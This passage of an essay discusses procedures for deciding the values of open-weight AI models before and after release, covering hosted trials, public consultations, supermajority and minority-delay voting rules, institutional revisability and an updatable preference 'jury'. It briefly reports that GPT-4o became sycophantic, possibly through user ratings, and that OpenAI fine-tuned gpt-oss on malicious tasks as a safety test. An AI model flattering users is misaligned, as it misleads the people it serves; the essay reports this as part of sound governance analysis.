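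OpenAI did some of this before it published gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard changes over time and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. A fixed limit would prevent small increases in danger from adding up over many releases. If ten successive releases were each 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth would be about 63% more dangerous than the model before the first.

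The developer should write the conditions for release before the hosted trial starts, since it will be tempted to relax them once it has a launch date. Someone other than the developer should judge whether it has met them. A trial can show that an assistant sides with users in 30% of quarrels, but people still have to decide whether that is too many.

### Asking the public

Consultation is meant to address a different problem, which is that people will have to live with values they had no part in choosing. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

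OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. This agreement is weak evidence of public support for the Model Spec, because participants never read it and OpenAI concedes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text.

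OpenAI tried turning disagreements into proposed changes both with an automated method and by having a researcher read the responses as a whole. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

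The exercise led to changes in the Model Spec, but OpenAI reports no measured effect on a model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went as far as training and evaluating a model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and assessed the principles. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the rest slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one clause in training a model that it released to customers. Because Anthropic decided what to do with the results, Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at L1, and OpenAI's would belong there too.

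Asking people to rank answers could also reward pleasant answers if participants react quickly, just as users' ratings may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. Ovadya and colleagues describe a hypothetical British citizens' assembly that would give people more time to think. A hundred people, chosen by lot to match the population, would hear from experts and affected groups and deliberate for 60 hours. This would cost far more per participant, but it would be a better basis for an irreversible choice.

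### Requiring more than a majority

A voting rule applies when the decision is made, after the trials and consultations. Qvortrup and Trueblood discuss three kinds of stricter requirement in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (2023). A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority of the votes, such as the 55% that Montenegro required for independence in 2006. A turnout rule requires enough people to vote. A double majority rule requires majorities in more than one group, as in Switzerland, where some proposals need both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

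Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that binding referendums on constitutional questions need broader support because voters can remove a government at the next election but usually can't revisit a referendum soon. A higher threshold also gives the losers more reason to accept the result. The main objection is that such rules favour the status quo and give some votes more weight than others. In British Columbia, 57% of voters backed electoral reform in 2005, but it failed because the law required 60%.

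For open weights, that bias is better justified, because it offsets the tendency of repeated reviews to favour publication. Suppose a board has nine members, and each has an independent 30% chance of voting to publish whenever the question comes up. If five votes are enough, the chance of publication is about 10% each time and 65% over ten votes. If six are needed, the chance falls to about 2.5% each time and 23% over ten votes.

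Real members don't vote independently, and if they never changed their minds, repeating the vote would make no difference. But the example shows why a board might also forbid a new vote unless someone presents new evidence.

A double majority rule, which requires a majority of each group on a panel, would prevent one group from outvoting another. Without it, if a panel has 60 users of a model and 40 people who don't use it, 51 users could approve a release that puts the others at risk. Somebody would still have to choose the groups, and there is no formula for choosing a threshold of 60% rather than 70%.

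### Letting a minority delay the decision

In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) proposes a way to protect future generations, who can't vote on laws that will affect them. If at least a third of legislators believed that a bill could seriously harm future people, they could postpone its final passage until after an election or demand a referendum. They would first have to present a plausible case. The bill's supporters would then have to rebut it, and a court would settle disputes over whether the case was good enough.

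The minority couldn't block the law for good. Ekeli hopes the delay would give people time to gather information and think of alternatives. The threat of delay might also lead the majority to write better bills. His proposal isn't about AI, but published weights can likewise affect people who had no chance to object when the developer released them. A similar rule could let ten members of a 30-person panel demand another period of hosted use if they had evidence of a serious risk that the trial hadn't covered.

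Members might also abuse this power, for example to help a rival company. Ekeli expects voters to punish legislators who abuse theirs too openly, but a company's panel members don't face elections. Preventing abuse would therefore depend more on the requirement to present evidence and on an independent judge.

His timetable would need changing too. He wants at least a year between the demand for a referendum and the vote. Popular open-weight models are often less than a year old, so many users could have moved on to newer models before the vote. A few months, with a fixed end date, would be more realistic.

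### Keeping the power to revise

A good procedure can still produce a bad choice, so someone needs the power to correct it later. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's ability to connect a well-founded complaint to a decision that changes what the institution does. This requires a way to record evidence, access to somebody responsible, a reasoned response that others can review, and the means to make a correction. OpenAI's exercise brought evidence to people who could change the Model Spec, but OpenAI doesn't describe any right for participants to have a rejection reviewed.

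Tran's other term is "retained option value", the practical room an institution still has to change course after it has committed itself. It differs from quasi-option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by not committing yet. Tran gives the example of two hospitals, neither of which can reliably correct a mistake. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. In the other, switching systems is easy, but nobody has to consider complaints.

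These ideas apply to the institutions that use AI, so they remain useful after a developer has published a model's weights. A hospital that runs an open-weight assistant can replace it even though the developer can't recall it. Tran considers a contractual right to leave weaker evidence of this ability than a tested switch to another system, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff who still have the necessary skills. These preparations cost money even when nothing is wrong, so a hospital under financial pressure may cut them.

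### A jury that developers can update

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a technical way to revise a system's values without retraining the main model. The method represents each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared scoring functions:

$$R_n(i)=w_{n,1}v_1(i)+\dots+w_{n,K}v_K(i)$$

Here R is person n's score for answer i. Each v measures one feature of the answer, such as respect for authority, and each w is how much that person cares about the feature. The developer learns the v functions once from a large set of preferences. When a user asks a question, the main model writes several answers, a "jury" of simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the jury, the developer asks new people a small set of questions and estimates only their weights w, which takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

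Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, not on real annotators. She specified by hand how strongly each group cared about six moral dimensions, including care, equality and purity. The estimated preferences ordered pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. This shows that the method can recover preferences that depend only on those six dimensions, as the simulated people's did by design. Real people may care about something that none of the scoring functions measures, and updating the weights w wouldn't capture it.

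The test's results also depended on the voting rule. Juries of 30 from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four rules that Freedman tried. Juries drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two of the rules most often produced one answer and the other two most often produced another. Whoever operates the system chooses the rule, the jury and the method for generating candidate answers, and could use any of these to steer the outcome.

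Keeping the jury current involves a trade-off as well. If the population's values move by at most δ in each period, and the jury combines people from the last ω periods, then old opinions add at most this much error:

$$\frac{(\omega-1)\delta}{2}$$

With five periods, the limit is 2δ. A shorter window keeps the jury more up to date but makes it smaller, unless the developer recruits more people each time.

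### Competitors, capture and a worldwide public

A developer that follows all these procedures may find that a rival releases a similar model first. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability, and Petropoulos and colleagues say neither company presented comparable tests. The researchers argue for shared release standards, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Without such standards, a procedure binds only the developers that adopt it, but it can still matter for a model that does something no public model yet does, or for a value choice that rivals don't share.

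Ovadya and colleagues respond to concerns about delay by arguing that democratic processes can be slow but needn't be, especially if organisations invest in better ones. That is plausible for a panel that already exists and has agreed rules, but a developer that starts recruiting members when the model is finished will lose months. Some delay is also deliberate, since people need time to find faults and object to them.

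Companies can also capture a consultation by choosing the question, the examples or the experts. OpenAI selected the prompts in its own exercise and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. Ovadya and colleagues suggest having independent organisations run such processes, but a developer keeps some influence if it pays the organiser and can pick another one next time. Publishing the question, the evidence and the reasons for rejecting any advice would at least make capture easier to detect.

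Deciding who should take part is harder. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. A panel of 100 people chosen in proportion to the world's population would have about four Americans. It would also have about 17 people from China and probably nobody from Taiwan, so it would be poorly suited to deciding how a model should discuss Taiwan.

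Choosing people by lot can work across borders without a shared electoral roll, but it doesn't determine how many seats each group should get. Ekeli relies on the principle that people should have a chance to influence decisions that seriously affect their living conditions. On that view, a panel should reserve places for the people most at risk, and perhaps require majority support among them. Such a panel still wouldn't have the authority of an election, because people outside it never agreed to let it represent them.

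### What still helps after an open release

Staged release, supermajorities and minority delays work only if they come before the weights are published. After that, they can govern the next version but not the copies already released. The same is true of a binding panel, even at L5, because the developer no longer controls those copies and can't give the panel control of them. A regulator's powers, such as those under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, are also most effective before the weights are public.

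Public consultation can change the values in the weights before release. After release, it can still reveal problems and help people choose a corrected version, but nobody has to install that version.

A value choice can still be revised as long as somebody controls how people use the model. A hosting company can replace the version it serves, and a hospital can stop using an assistant that gives bad advice. Either could also run the model behind a jury like Freedman's and keep updating it. But the jury is separate from the model's weights, so a person who runs the weights at home can leave it out.
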